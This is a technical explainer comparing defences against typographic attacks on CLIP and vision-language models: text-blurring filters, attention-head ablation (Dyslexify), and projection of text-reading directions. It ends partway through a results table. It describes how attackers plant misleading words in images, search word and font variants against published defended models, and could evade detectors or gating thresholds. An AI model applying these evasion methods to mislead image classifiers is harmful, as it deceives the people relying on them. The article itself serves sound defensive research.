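# Suppressing an input channel inside a model versus filtering inputs before the model sees them

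## The two places where an information channel can be closed

A model that accepts photographs, recordings or documents takes in many kinds of information, each of which is called an information channel. The words visible in a photograph are one channel, and a speaker's tone in a recording is another. Some channels can influence the model's output when they should not, and an engineer can close such a channel in two places. An input filter changes or deletes part of the input before the model receives it. Activation-space suppression lets the whole input through, then alters the model's activations (the vectors of numbers that the network computes for each piece of the input) so that the unwanted information no longer affects the output.

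The standard example of a misleading channel is a photograph of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod". In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) put wrong labels on several common items and gave the photographs to CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with text from the internet. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The researchers called this a typographic attack, in which someone places readable words in an image and the model classifies the image by the words instead of what it shows. OpenAI said the attack takes "no more technology than pen and paper". Goh and colleagues also printed words over 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. The word "trash", covering under 8% of the pixels, changed CLIP's top answer to "waste container" 95.4% of the time, and "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat"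 46.5% of the time.

Newer models are better at resisting misleading text in images, though unevenly. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) photographed objects beside handwritten notes and made each model choose between the object and the written word. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models scored 98% with the writing covered and 37% with it visible. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models of CLIP's type, compared with under 3 points for GPT-4o and about 8 for Claude Sonnet 4.

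### One photograph on its way to an answer

We can see where the word "iPod" could have been stopped by following the same photograph through a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in text. This is more useful than following it through the CLIP version in the 2021 tests, which was a ResNet, an older design that does not cut images into patches. We use Gemma 3 because its numbers are convenient. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes its processing.

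The model cuts the photograph, which is 896 by 896 pixels, into 4,096 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026) gives the number of patches as N = HW/P², where H and W are the image's height and width and P is the side of a patch. An image encoder turns each patch into a vector and mixes information between patches, so traces of the label can end up in vectors for parts of the picture that don't contain it. The model then pools the 4,096 vectors into 256 visual tokens, each in the same format as the vector for a piece of text. Other models shrink the image differently. For example, Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

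From here on, the model processes the image together with the user's question. In the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, the language model receives the patch vectors in its context just like any other token (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). Each token has a running vector called the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every layer reads from this vector and adds an update to it, which *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) writes as X_new = X_old + ΔX. Some updates come from attention heads, small units that work in parallel and carry information from one token to another. Others come from feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next word of its answer, from which it produces "apple"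 or "iPod".

An input filter acts at the start of this path, on the pixels. It can blur the label, paint over it or replace it with another word. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested ten kinds of edit on 600 attacked images with two vision-language models. Edits that kept the word's meaning, such as mild blurring, rotation or a new font, left it legible and closed little of the channel, raising average accuracy only from 57% to 65%. Edits that changed or removed the meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% that the models reached without the added words.

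Suppression can act at any point after the input enters the model. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) disables a small set of attention heads in CLIP's image encoder. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) intervenes later, in the language model's residual stream.

Some models receive the image at more than one point, which matters for suppression but hardly at all for a filter. In designs of the DeepStack type, visual features enter the language model at its input and again at deeper layers. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, recolored one object in a photograph and sent the altered version through only one of these points. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers about the object changed when the new color entered at the deeper layers, and 5% when it entered at the input. In two Qwen3-VL models,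 the color entering at the input determined the answers, and altering it at the deeper layers changed none. These edits concerned color, and written words may behave differently. A defender who cleans the activations only at the input could miss the features that affect the answer, whereas a filter on the photograph changes what the model receives at every point.

### Projection, worked by hand

The most common way to remove information from an activation is projection. Suppose that a vector h is the activation for one token, and that a direction u, a vector of length 1, represents the unwanted information. Projection subtracts from h its component along u:

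h' = h − (h·u)u

The dot product h·u, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far h points along u. If h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h·u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2u from h gives h' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along u is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

A second activation, (3.8, 3.4), has a component of 5 along u, and projection turns it into (0.8, −0.6) as well. Projection closes a channel in the sense that inputs that differed only along u become identical, so a later layer can't tell them apart from this vector alone. It can fail by removing something useful that the model also stores along u, or by leaving part of the word's trace that lies along another direction.

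Real activations have thousands of entries, and a defender has to find u from data. Steinberg and Gal compare a photograph's activations before and after painting out its text, and look for the directions that account for most of the difference. They then subtract the components along several of these directions, scaled by a strength α, which they keep at 1 for full removal. At α = 0.5, the example above would give (1.4, 0.2), with half the original component remaining.

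Head ablation and steering are related to projection and work on the same vectors. Head ablation sets the output of selected attention heads to zero, so it removes whatever those heads would have added, in any direction. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, or removes one, to change the model's behavior in a desired way.

### Deleting text, deleting attacks, and denying text authority

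Someone who asks for protection against words in images may want any of three things. Two questions about the apple photograph distinguish them: what is the object, and what is written on the label?

Removing the whole text channel keeps the label from distorting the model's answer about the object, but it also prevents the model from answering questions about the label. Blurring every piece of text does this at the input, and disabling the attention heads that carry text aims to do it inside the model. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this loss and recommend their altered CLIP models only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the usefulness of reading text.

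A filter that deleted only malicious text would remove the planted word and keep street signs and price tags, but nothing about the written word "iPod" marks it as malicious. QuISE, the filter of Lu and colleagues, does not need to decide whether text is malicious. It uses the target model to find the text that could affect the answer to the current question, makes two copies of the image in which different irrelevant words replace that text, and adopts the new answer only if both copies produce the same one. When the question is what the object is, both copies should produce "apple". When the question is what the label says, the copies should produce different answers, and QuISE then keeps the answer to the original photograph.

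Denying the text authority means the model can still read the label but answers "apple". Lu and colleagues use one such attempt as a comparison, artifact-aware prompting, which tells the model to look for suspicious text or logos before answering the question. It changes neither the pixels nor the activations and relies on the model to follow the instruction. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material a model processes so that the model obeys them instead of its user. Denying authority is the natural aim there, because an assistant summarizing an email may have to report a planted instruction but must not carry it out.

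These aims require different evidence. If an experimenter can still recover the word "iPod" from the model's activations, a defense meant to delete the channel has not fully done so, but one meant only to deny authority to the word may be working as intended. A collapse in text-reading scores is expected when a defense deletes the channel, but it is a serious fault in a filter for malicious content.

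### Who can use which defense

A filter needs control only over the model's input, so its operator can place it in front of a local model or one that a company offers only over a network. Lu and colleagues built QuISE without access to parameters, gradients, output probabilities or intermediate representations, and ran it on OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1-mini as well as on open-weight models.

Steinberg and Gal suppress a channel inside the model with hooks, small pieces of code that intercept and change a layer's output while the model runs. This requires access to the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model cannot do it unless the provider applies the suppression or offers it as a setting.

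### What to measure

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, but researchers count it in different ways. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, distinguish a targeted rate, the share of images that the model assigns to the class named in the attack text, from an untargeted rate, the share it assigns to any wrong class. They test only on the 30,940 of 50,000 images that the model classified correctly beforehand, so that ordinary mistakes do not count as successful attacks. For example, if a model classifies 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and labels reading "iPod" then make it classify 200 of those 800 as iPods and another 100 as something else wrong, the targeted rate is 25% and the untargeted rate is 37.5%. Dividing by all 1,000 photographs would instead give 20% and 30%.

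Utility retention is a defended model's score on ordinary tasks as a share of the undefended model's score. A model that falls from 80 to 76 retains 95%. The figure means little without details of the tasks, because almost any defense that removes text will look harmless on a test whose images contain no text. Lu and colleagues tested their method on two benchmarks where this is a hard test, since every question requires reading text in the image. They also report a recovery rate, the share of answers made wrong by the attack that the defense corrects, and a harm rate, the share of answers still correct under attack that the defense makes wrong. QuISE had a recovery rate of 67.9–75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5–1.1%.

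A third measure is how much information remains inside the model. Experimenters can test this with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations. In every undefended CLIP model that Hufe and colleagues examined, a probe on the final layer identified the word printed over the image with more than 99% accuracy. If a probe's accuracy drops to chance after suppression, that is good evidence that no linear classifier can recover the information at that point in the model, though a more powerful predictor might still succeed. Concept erasure transforms activations to guarantee mathematically that a stated class of predictors can't recover an attribute. Probes can also mislead. Hufe and colleagues trained one that perfectly separated images with printed-on words from ordinary images, but it classified many photographs containing real-world text as text-free because it had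 learned to detect the look of the artificial lettering.

A filter adds time or computation to every input. The blurring filter that Hufe and colleagues tested runs a text detector on each image, and QuISE may need the model's answers to three versions of a photograph, in addition to finding and replacing the text. Head ablation requires one search per model for the right heads and adds nothing afterwards. Projection adds a dot product and a subtraction for each direction, token and layer, which is a tiny fraction of the layer's own computation.

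### What the attacker knows

All of these figures depend on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which change to the input will move the output most. *Pixels still beat text* describes such an attack on CLIP, which takes the derivative of a class probability with respect to the image, shifts the pixels along it, and repeats until the classification flips. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. This is enough access for an attack with handwritten labels, so Goh and colleagues counted six-year-olds among the possible adversaries.

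An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against it, with or without access to the model's weights. Hufe and colleagues call testing against such attackers standard practice. The attacker looks for different inputs depending on whether the defense is a filter or suppression inside the model. The attacker can get past a filter that blurs detected text by using lettering that the detector misses and the model still reads, while getting past projection requires a word that the model represents outside the directions the defender removed.

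## Blurring words in photographs versus disabling the parts of CLIP that read them

Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify, their defense that ablates attention heads in CLIP, with a simple filter that blurs the words in a photograph. On the same five models and the same attacked images, the filter gave higher accuracy at every model size. A reviewer had suggested the comparison, which appears in an appendix, and two later papers that improved on Dyslexify did not repeat it.

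### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a vector and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, and training brought the vectors of matching images and captions close together. To classify a photograph without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification, a user writes one sentence per candidate label, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP picks the label whose sentence vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image vector. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, give the probability of label i as

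p(i) = exp(cos(wᵢ, x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, x)/τ)

Here x is the image vector, wᵢ is the sentence vector for label i, cos is the cosine of the angle between them, and τ is a number learned in training that sets how much small differences in cosine matter. Suppose the photograph of the labeled apple has a cosine of 0.25 with "a photo of an apple" and 0.28 with "a photo of an iPod", and τ is 0.01. The difference of 0.03 makes "iPod" e³, or about 20, times as likely as "apple", so CLIP gives it a probability of 95%. A written word can therefore change CLIP's answer by turning the image vector only slightly.

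CLIP models with a transformer encoder compute the image vector x from the final state of the class token, an extra token that corresponds to no patch of the photograph. Attention heads carry information from the patches to this token, layer by layer, so a word in the photograph can affect the classification only if information about it reaches the class token.

### How researchers make the attacked images

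For their main test, Hufe and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial at a random place on each photograph in ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They called the result ImageNet-100-Typo, and did the same to photographs of food and aircraft.

Three smaller sets use notes attached to objects. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) combined 20 objects with 8 misleading words in 180 photographs, a set later papers call Disentangling. For the PAINT set, in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to write the name of one object on a sticky note and put it on another, for example "desk" on a mug. They collected 110 images. Azuma and Matsui considered these sets too small and added RTA-100, with 1,000 images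 in 100 categories. Each photograph accounts for 0.9 percentage points of the score on PAINT and 0.6 on Disentangling, so a difference of two or three points on either means little.

Westerhoff and colleagues found that printed overlays mislead models in much the same way as real handwritten notes, so ImageNet-100-Typo is a reasonable stand-in for such notes when measuring how vulnerable CLIP is. We can't infer from this whether a text detector finds handwriting as easily as Arial, which matters for any filter that depends on a detector.

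### How Dyslexify finds the heads

To find where in the encoder the word reaches the class token, the researchers first trained two linear probes on that token's vector at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the printed word. Accuracy for the object climbed gradually, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers and rose steeply in the second half of the model. Attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes and feed-forward layers tended to lower it, so the researchers searched only the attention heads.

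They then measured how much each head attends to text. In each head, the class token distributes weights over the patches, and the head carries information from each patch in proportion to its weight. The researchers printed words across the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs that contained little other text, and for each photograph they computed

share on text = attention to the text patches / attention to all patches

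A head's typographic attention score is the sum of these shares over the photographs. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a head that spread its attention evenly would put one seventh of it on the bottom two rows. Most heads in ViT-B, the smallest of the five models, did not attend disproportionately to the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. These heads were all in the second half of the model, and the word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after their layers.

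A head that attends to text may also serve other purposes, so Dyslexify doesn't disable heads on the score alone. It starts with the highest-scoring head and works down the list, testing the effect of disabling each one in addition to those already chosen. If accuracy on attacked images does not improve, it skips the head. Otherwise it disables the head, unless accuracy on ordinary images would fall more than one percentage point below the original model's, in which case the search stops. The search also stops after ten skips in a row. Dyslexify chose 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B, 29 of 288 in ViT-L, 24 of 384 in ViT-H, 29 of 480 in ViT-G and 26 of 576 in ViT-bigG.

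Dyslexify removes only what the chosen heads contribute to the class token. Those heads update the patch tokens as before.

To check that the chosen heads cause the errors, the researchers varied how much, in each head, the class token attended to itself instead of to the patches. The more it attended to itself, the less the printed word influenced the answer.

### What the ablation gains and costs

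On ImageNet-100-Typo, Dyslexify raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model. The search had used images made in the same way, so the datasets with notes are a better test of whether the gains carry over. Accuracy on those rose by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, 15 to 22 on PAINT and 9 to 31 on Disentangling. On Disentangling, ViT-G gained the least, going from 57.8% to 67.2%, and ViT-B gained the most, going from 53.9% to 85.0%.

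Accuracy on ordinary classification hardly fell. The largest losses were 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food, both in ViT-L. The main loss was in reading, which these datasets don't measure well because recognizing food or aircraft rarely requires it. IIIT5K tests reading with cropped photographs of words, and the model has to pick the written word from a list. With the shorter list, accuracy fell by 30.5 points in ViT-B, 30.3 in ViT-L, 12.2 in ViT-H, 13.7 in ViT-G and 20.4 in ViT-bigG. Utility retention on this task was 45% for ViT-B and 81% for ViT-H.

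Disabling the heads only partly suppresses the channel. With 24 heads disabled, ViT-H still chose the right word 51% of the time, so information about the letters must reach the class token by other routes.

### Skin lesions

Some classifiers are used for tasks that don't involve reading text, so a drop in accuracy on IIIT5K doesn't matter for them. One is WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L adapted to photographs of skin lesions. Hufe and colleagues added misleading text to four sets of these photographs and ran their head search on one set, ISIC2019. The table gives accuracy in percent.

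| Image set | Ordinary, original model | Ordinary, heads disabled | Attacked, original model | Attacked, heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.80 | 77.47 | 55.19 | 70.92 |
| Melanoma | 84.10 | 84.40 | 62.10 | 81.40 |
| BCN20k | 31.99 | 32.49 | 19.65 | 26.46 |
| HAM10k | 35.66 | 40.20 | 19.48 | 24.42 |

Adding a few printed words to the images lowered the medical model's accuracy by 12 to 23 points. Disabling the heads restored 88% of the lost accuracy on the Melanoma set but only 31% on HAM10k, where the model must distinguish seven diagnoses. Accuracy on images without added words rose on three of the four sets. The researchers did not test blurring on these images. It might work less well than on everyday photographs if the words lie across the lesion, because it would also blur the evidence for the diagnosis.

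### Blurring against ablation

The filter that Hufe and colleagues tested has two parts. PaddleOCR, an open-source text detector, draws a box around each piece of text, and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 25 pixels smears everything inside the box. The rest of the photograph stays as it was. These are the accuracies in percent on ImageNet-100-Typo:

| Model | No defense | Blur | Heads disabled | Both |
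|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.94 | 68.52 | 66.84 | 67.86 |
| ViT-L | 51.90 | 75.12 | 72.22 | 74.30 |
| ViT-H | 54.08 | 79.98 | 75.34 | 80.00 |
| ViT-G | 46.70 | 79.56 | 68.76 | 78.48 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.90 | 80.84 | 78.64 | 80.52 |

And on ImageNet-100 without added words:

| Model | No defense | Blur | Heads disabled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.36 | 74.32 | 75.00 | 74.64 |
| ViT-L | 79.76 | 79.48 | 79.52 | 79.50 |
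| ViT-H | 83.74 | 83.88 | 83.40 | 83.50 |
| ViT-G | 83.24 | 83.20 | 82.58 | 82.52 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.06 | 84.94 | 84.72 | 84.60 |

On attacked images, accuracy is higher with the blur than with ablation, by between 1.7 points (ViT-B) and 10.8 points (ViT-G). The printed words lower ViT-G's accuracy by 36.5 points, of which the blur restores 32.9 and ablation 22.1. Across the five models, the blur restores 79–90% of the lost accuracy and ablation restores 60–73%. We wouldn't expect either defense to restore all of it, because the lettering also covers part of the object.

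Combining the defenses gave no useful improvement over blurring alone. The combination was slightly worse in four models and 0.02 points better in ViT-H. This is probably because the chosen heads have little text to process once the words are illegible, so disabling them removes only whatever else they contribute.

On ordinary photographs, both defenses are cheap. The blur never changed accuracy by more than 0.3 points, and ablation never by more than 0.7.

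The conditions suited both defenses, because the head search had used training images of the same kind and large printed letters in common fonts are easy for a text detector to find. Hufe and colleagues report no blur results for RTA-100, Disentangling or PAINT, so they have shown that the filter is better for clearly printed words but have not shown this for handwritten notes. They did not run it on IIIT5K either. Every photograph in that set consists of a word, so a filter with a working detector would erase what the model has to read and would probably reduce accuracy more than ablation does.

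### Running cost and insight

Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that blurring is a strong baseline. They defend ablation on the grounds that blurring requires extra computation for every image, which ablation does not, and that blurring doesn't help explain why CLIP fails.

Ablating heads saves computation only if the operator processes enough images to make up for the time spent finding those heads. On one Nvidia H200 processor, the search took 3,818 seconds (about an hour) for ViT-B and 24,237 seconds (nearly seven hours) for ViT-H. The researchers don't report the detector's running time. If it took 50 milliseconds per image on the same processor, the detector would use as much time as the search after about 76,000 images with ViT-B and 485,000 with ViT-H. A service that handles a million photographs a day would pass both totals within a day, but a clinic that handles 300 a day would need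 more than four years to reach the ViT-H total. The search could be much shorter, since the researchers found that a small sample of the training images leads to nearly the same heads. Ablation therefore saves computation for a busy operator, but it is less accurate under attack than blurring. The same detector and blur also worked for all five models without adjustment, while Dyslexify needs a new search and access to the weights for each one.

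Understanding a model can lead to better defenses, though it does not protect users by itself. For example, Hufe and colleagues examined the ViT-B head with the highest typographic attention score and found that it gave the image patches more weight when a photograph contained text. The ordinary ImageNet photographs that drew unusually high weights contained watermarks or copyright tags. A head's behavior can therefore indicate whether an image contains text to suppress, and a later method uses this.

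### Earlier defenses

Earlier methods learned a correction from examples. Materzyńska and colleagues trained a projection that reduces CLIP's final vector from 512 numbers to 256. The training pulled together the vectors of a photograph and of the same photograph with a word printed on it, and pushed apart the vectors of images that shared only the word. This "forget to spell" projection raised accuracy on their 180 photographs from 49.4% to 77.2%. But when Azuma and Matsui applied the projection to ten ordinary datasets, average accuracy fell from 61.6% to 49.5%.

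Azuma and Matsui's own method, Defense-Prefix, changes the sentences and leaves the image and its activations alone. It inserts one learned vector before each class name, so that the sentence for "mouse" matches a photograph of a mouse but no longer one of a dog wearing a tag that reads "mouse". Average accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5% on the three sets with notes and fell by 0.6 points on the ordinary datasets. Ilharco and colleagues retrained the image encoder on attacked images and then mixed the new weights with the old ones. In Azuma and Matsui's tests, this did better than Defense-Prefix on printed words but reached only 55.0% on the notes.

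Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify with Defense-Prefix on ViT-L. Dyslexify scored higher on RTA-100 (71.0% versus 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% versus 71.8%), but lower on Disentangling (60.6% versus 82.8%).

Another approach uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to represent an activation as a combination of a few features, each ideally with a recognizable meaning. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* that they could steer the model through 10–15% of the features in its deeper layers, and they used such features to defend it against typographic attacks.

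### Choosing heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labeled photographs because it measures accuracy after every trial. In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, replaced the trials with a calculation. They draw random directions in the space of a head's output and calculate how the output along each direction would change if the head attended slightly more to patch j:

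change = Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F)

Aⱼ is the attention the patch already receives, Vⱼ is how far the patch's content points along the direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all patches. The change is positive when a patch contributes more than average. If the positive changes fall mainly on patches with text, the direction probably relates to lettering, and a head with many such directions is a candidate for suppression. By default, the method selects heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation above the mean for their layer.

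This took 1,280 unlabeled images, with text added in known places, and 7.5 to 46 seconds per model on an Nvidia A100. That speed makes Hufe and colleagues' argument about runtime computation much stronger. Averaged over five CLIP models, accuracy was 71.7% on RTA-100 and 78.7% on Disentangling, compared with 67.0% and 67.6% for Dyslexify with a similarly small sample of images. Across the five models, CLIP still assigned 13–23% of RTA-100 images to the written label, down from 31–46%.

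*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the same group's November paper, adds a way to suppress heads only when needed. The researchers first train a sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, on the output of each head in the last fifth of the layers. For each feature in the dictionary, they collect the images that activate it most and measure how similar those images are to one another. The images for a Siamese cat feature are all pictures of Siamese cats, while those for a lettering feature include product labels, book covers and watermarked photographs that otherwise have little in common. The average similarity, called the clarity score, is therefore low for heads that carry text. They also use a text attribution score, which resembles the July calculation.

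In each selected head, the method moves all of the class token's attention away from the patches and onto the class token itself. The gated version does this only when the head's output is unusually large. It measures the length φ of the vector that the head adds to the class token, and suppresses the head if

(φ − μ)/σ > θ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ on photographs without text. With μ = 10, σ = 2 and θ = 1, for example, the head stays active until φ exceeds 12.

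The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models. The last column gives results on a version of ImageNet-100 to which an image-editing model added realistic text, such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks.

| Defense | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
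| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Clarity score, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Text attribution, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

Gating gives up some protection to preserve accuracy on ordinary photographs. It is most useful in ViT-bigG, where constantly suppressing the heads chosen by clarity score lowered that accuracy by 3.3 points and gated suppression lowered it by 0.4. Selecting heads by clarity score is label-free, but the researchers set θ by maximizing accuracy on attacked images, which requires labels.

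They also tested whether the choice of heads matters by suppressing 20 random sets of the same size in each model. On average, this changed accuracy on attacked images by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the model, and it did far more damage to ordinary classification. Suppressing the selected heads worked better than suppressing even the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG.

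The July and November papers compare their methods only with Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify and an undefended model, not with a blurring filter. On ImageNet-100-Typo, the blur beat Dyslexify by an average of 4.4 points, while on the edited photographs the two ungated November methods beat it by 3.9 and 5.3 points. Those methods might match the blur, but the images differ and nobody has compared them directly. The November paper also doesn't measure how much reading ability its methods remove, so we can't tell whether their better protection comes with a larger drop in accuracy on a test like IIIT5K.

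### When the encoder is part of a larger model

Dyslexify protects only the class token. Hufe and colleagues point out that LLaVA, a vision-language model built on CLIP, also uses the patch tokens, so words in an image can still affect its answer. Each patch token starts as an encoding of the pixels in its patch, so it contains traces of the letters before any attention head acts.

Liu and colleagues adapted their July method to this setting by setting the output of the selected heads to zero for every token. They tested it on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs with misleading text. Average accuracy under attack rose from 70.1% to 71.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 48.2% to 49.8% in Gemma3-12B, and did not change in InternVL3.5-14B. The paper calls the gains substantial, but they are small compared with the drop the attack causes. In the November paper, Gemma3-12B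 answered 94.6% of the questions correctly when the photographs contained no misleading text, so the attack lowers its accuracy by about 46 points and suppression restores fewer than two.

Gating made little difference. Of 3,166 questions at the easiest attack level, Gemma3-12B answered 1,605 correctly with no defense, 1,636 with constant suppression and 1,653 with gating. Liu and colleagues also found that disabling an equal number of random heads in the same layers worked about as well at the easy and medium levels, and they do not claim that their selection is better in these larger models.

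A filter avoids the difficulty with patch tokens because it removes the letters before the encoder divides the image into patches. This could matter a good deal, since Lu and colleagues found that image edits that removed or changed the words' meaning restored most of the lost accuracy in two vision-language models. They used different models and questions from RIO-Bench, so the results are not directly comparable.

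### Searching for a word that still works

Hufe and colleagues did not test Dyslexify against an adaptive attacker. They argue that such a test is not feasible because typographic attacks are "inherently non-differentiable". An attacker can use a gradient to adjust pixels in small steps, but can't choose a word this way because there are no small steps from "iPod" to another word.

That rules out one method of search, but the attacker can still try many words and keep the one that works best. Using 200 words, three fonts, three sizes and nine positions gives 16,200 versions of a photograph, which the attacker could test in under three minutes at 100 images per second. Hufe and colleagues released their defended models, so anyone can run such a search privately and as often as they like.

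Other researchers have already built attacks that need no gradients. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) used the target model itself to generate misleading labels. These resembled the true label, such as "Audi" for a Volkswagen, and lowered accuracy more than random labels did. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on attacks against household robots, describes SceneTAP, a system that uses a language model to choose the wording and placement of text so that it looks natural. SceneTAP misled leading vision-language models even when the text was in a physical scene. Neither attack was tested on a CLIP model with disabled heads, so it is unknown how much a search would reduce Dyslexify's gains.

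An attacker facing Dyslexify would look for lettering that the remaining heads still pass on, and the IIIT5K results show that they pass on a good deal of it. Changing the wording or font may not be enough. In the November paper, scrambled letters produced nearly the same ranking of heads as real words, which suggests that the selected heads respond to the shapes of writing in general. Liu and colleagues list extreme warping, very low contrast and attacks on unselected heads as plausible strategies they did not test. With gating, the attacker could also look for text that changes the answer while keeping each head's output just below the threshold.

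An attacker could use the same kind of search against the blur, targeting PaddleOCR instead of the heads. Hufe and colleagues did not test that either, so their ranking of the two defenses applies only to attackers who have not adapted to them.

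## Removing the text-reading directions from a vision-language model

Disabling text-reading heads in the image encoders of vision-language models recovered less than two points of accuracy under attack. Steinberg and Gal intervened later, after the image had entered the language model, and used projection instead of head ablation. On Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy at reading text in photographs by up to 86 points, and a milder version left other visual skills mostly intact. In the other four models, removing the ability to read did more damage to other visual skills. Steinberg and Gal did not test whether any of the five models became harder to mislead.

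### Learning the directions from painted-over photographs

The five models have between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Three are Qwen3-VL models of different sizes, and the others are Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5-4B. The photographs came from EgoTextVQA, a set of questions about signs, labels and screens seen from a first-person viewpoint.

Steinberg and Gal first made a copy of each photograph without its text. They took the boxes that the dataset's annotations draw around the text, enlarged them by 10%, and used an inpainting model, which fills a gap in an image with plausible surroundings, to paint over what was inside. They ran both versions through the model and subtracted the activations at each layer ℓ:

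Δh_ℓ = h_ℓ(original) − h_ℓ(painted over)

Whatever the two versions share, such as the shop behind a sign, should largely cancel out, leaving the change that the text made. The researchers collected these differences from 315 photographs and used principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for most of them. They then subtracted the components of the model's residual stream along those directions while the model answered questions about other photographs. They did this at chosen layers and for every token, including those in the user's question and the model's answer.

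A painted-over photograph is what an input filter would produce, so this suppression is derived from a filter's output. A filter has to find the text in every photograph a user submits, whereas the projection needs filtered copies of only 315 photographs, in which the text was already marked. The analysis takes about 15 minutes per model. However, the directions can also encode any flaw in the filtering, such as a smudge where a sign used to be.

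### What a principal component is

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. For example, the four difference vectors (3, 4), (−3, −4), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a mean of zero. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the first two have components of 5 and −5 and the others have components of 0, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is (25 + 25 + 0 + 0)/4 = 12.5. Along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), the variance is only (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The first principal component is therefore (0.6, 0.8), which carries 12.5/13, or about 96%, of the variance. With longer vectors, each new component is perpendicular to the earlier ones and carries as much of the remaining variance as possible.

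Activations in Qwen3-VL-4B have 2,560 entries, but the first component at layer 17 accounted for 72.9% of the variance in the differences, so the effect of text on the activations varies between photographs mostly along one direction.

The first component's 72.9% share of the variance does not measure how much of the model's reading ability depends on it. Removing that component at layer 17 lowered reading accuracy by 32.0 points. Removing the first three components lowered it by 41.2 points, the first five by 53.6 and the first ten by 54.6. The second to fifth components together hold at most 27.1% of the variance, but also removing them lowered accuracy by another 21.6 points.

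### How much reading the projection removes

Steinberg and Gal ignored case and punctuation and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right text or was part of it. An answer that gives only part of a sign's text can therefore count as correct.

The researchers learned the directions on EgoTextVQA and also tested them on OCRBench, which includes irregular and artistic lettering, and InfoVQA, which asks about infographics. The table shows the largest drop in reading accuracy, in percentage points, from projection at a single layer, and the layer where it occurred.

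| Model | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69.6 (layer 18) | 30.8 (layer 30) | 22.0 (layer 4) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62.4 (layer 26) | 20.0 (layer 26) | 72.0 (layer 26) |
| Phi-4 | 44.3 (layer 8) | 4.0 (layer 1) | 18.0 (layer 10) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 75.3 (layer 2) | 69.0 (layer 2) | 29.0 (layer 17) |

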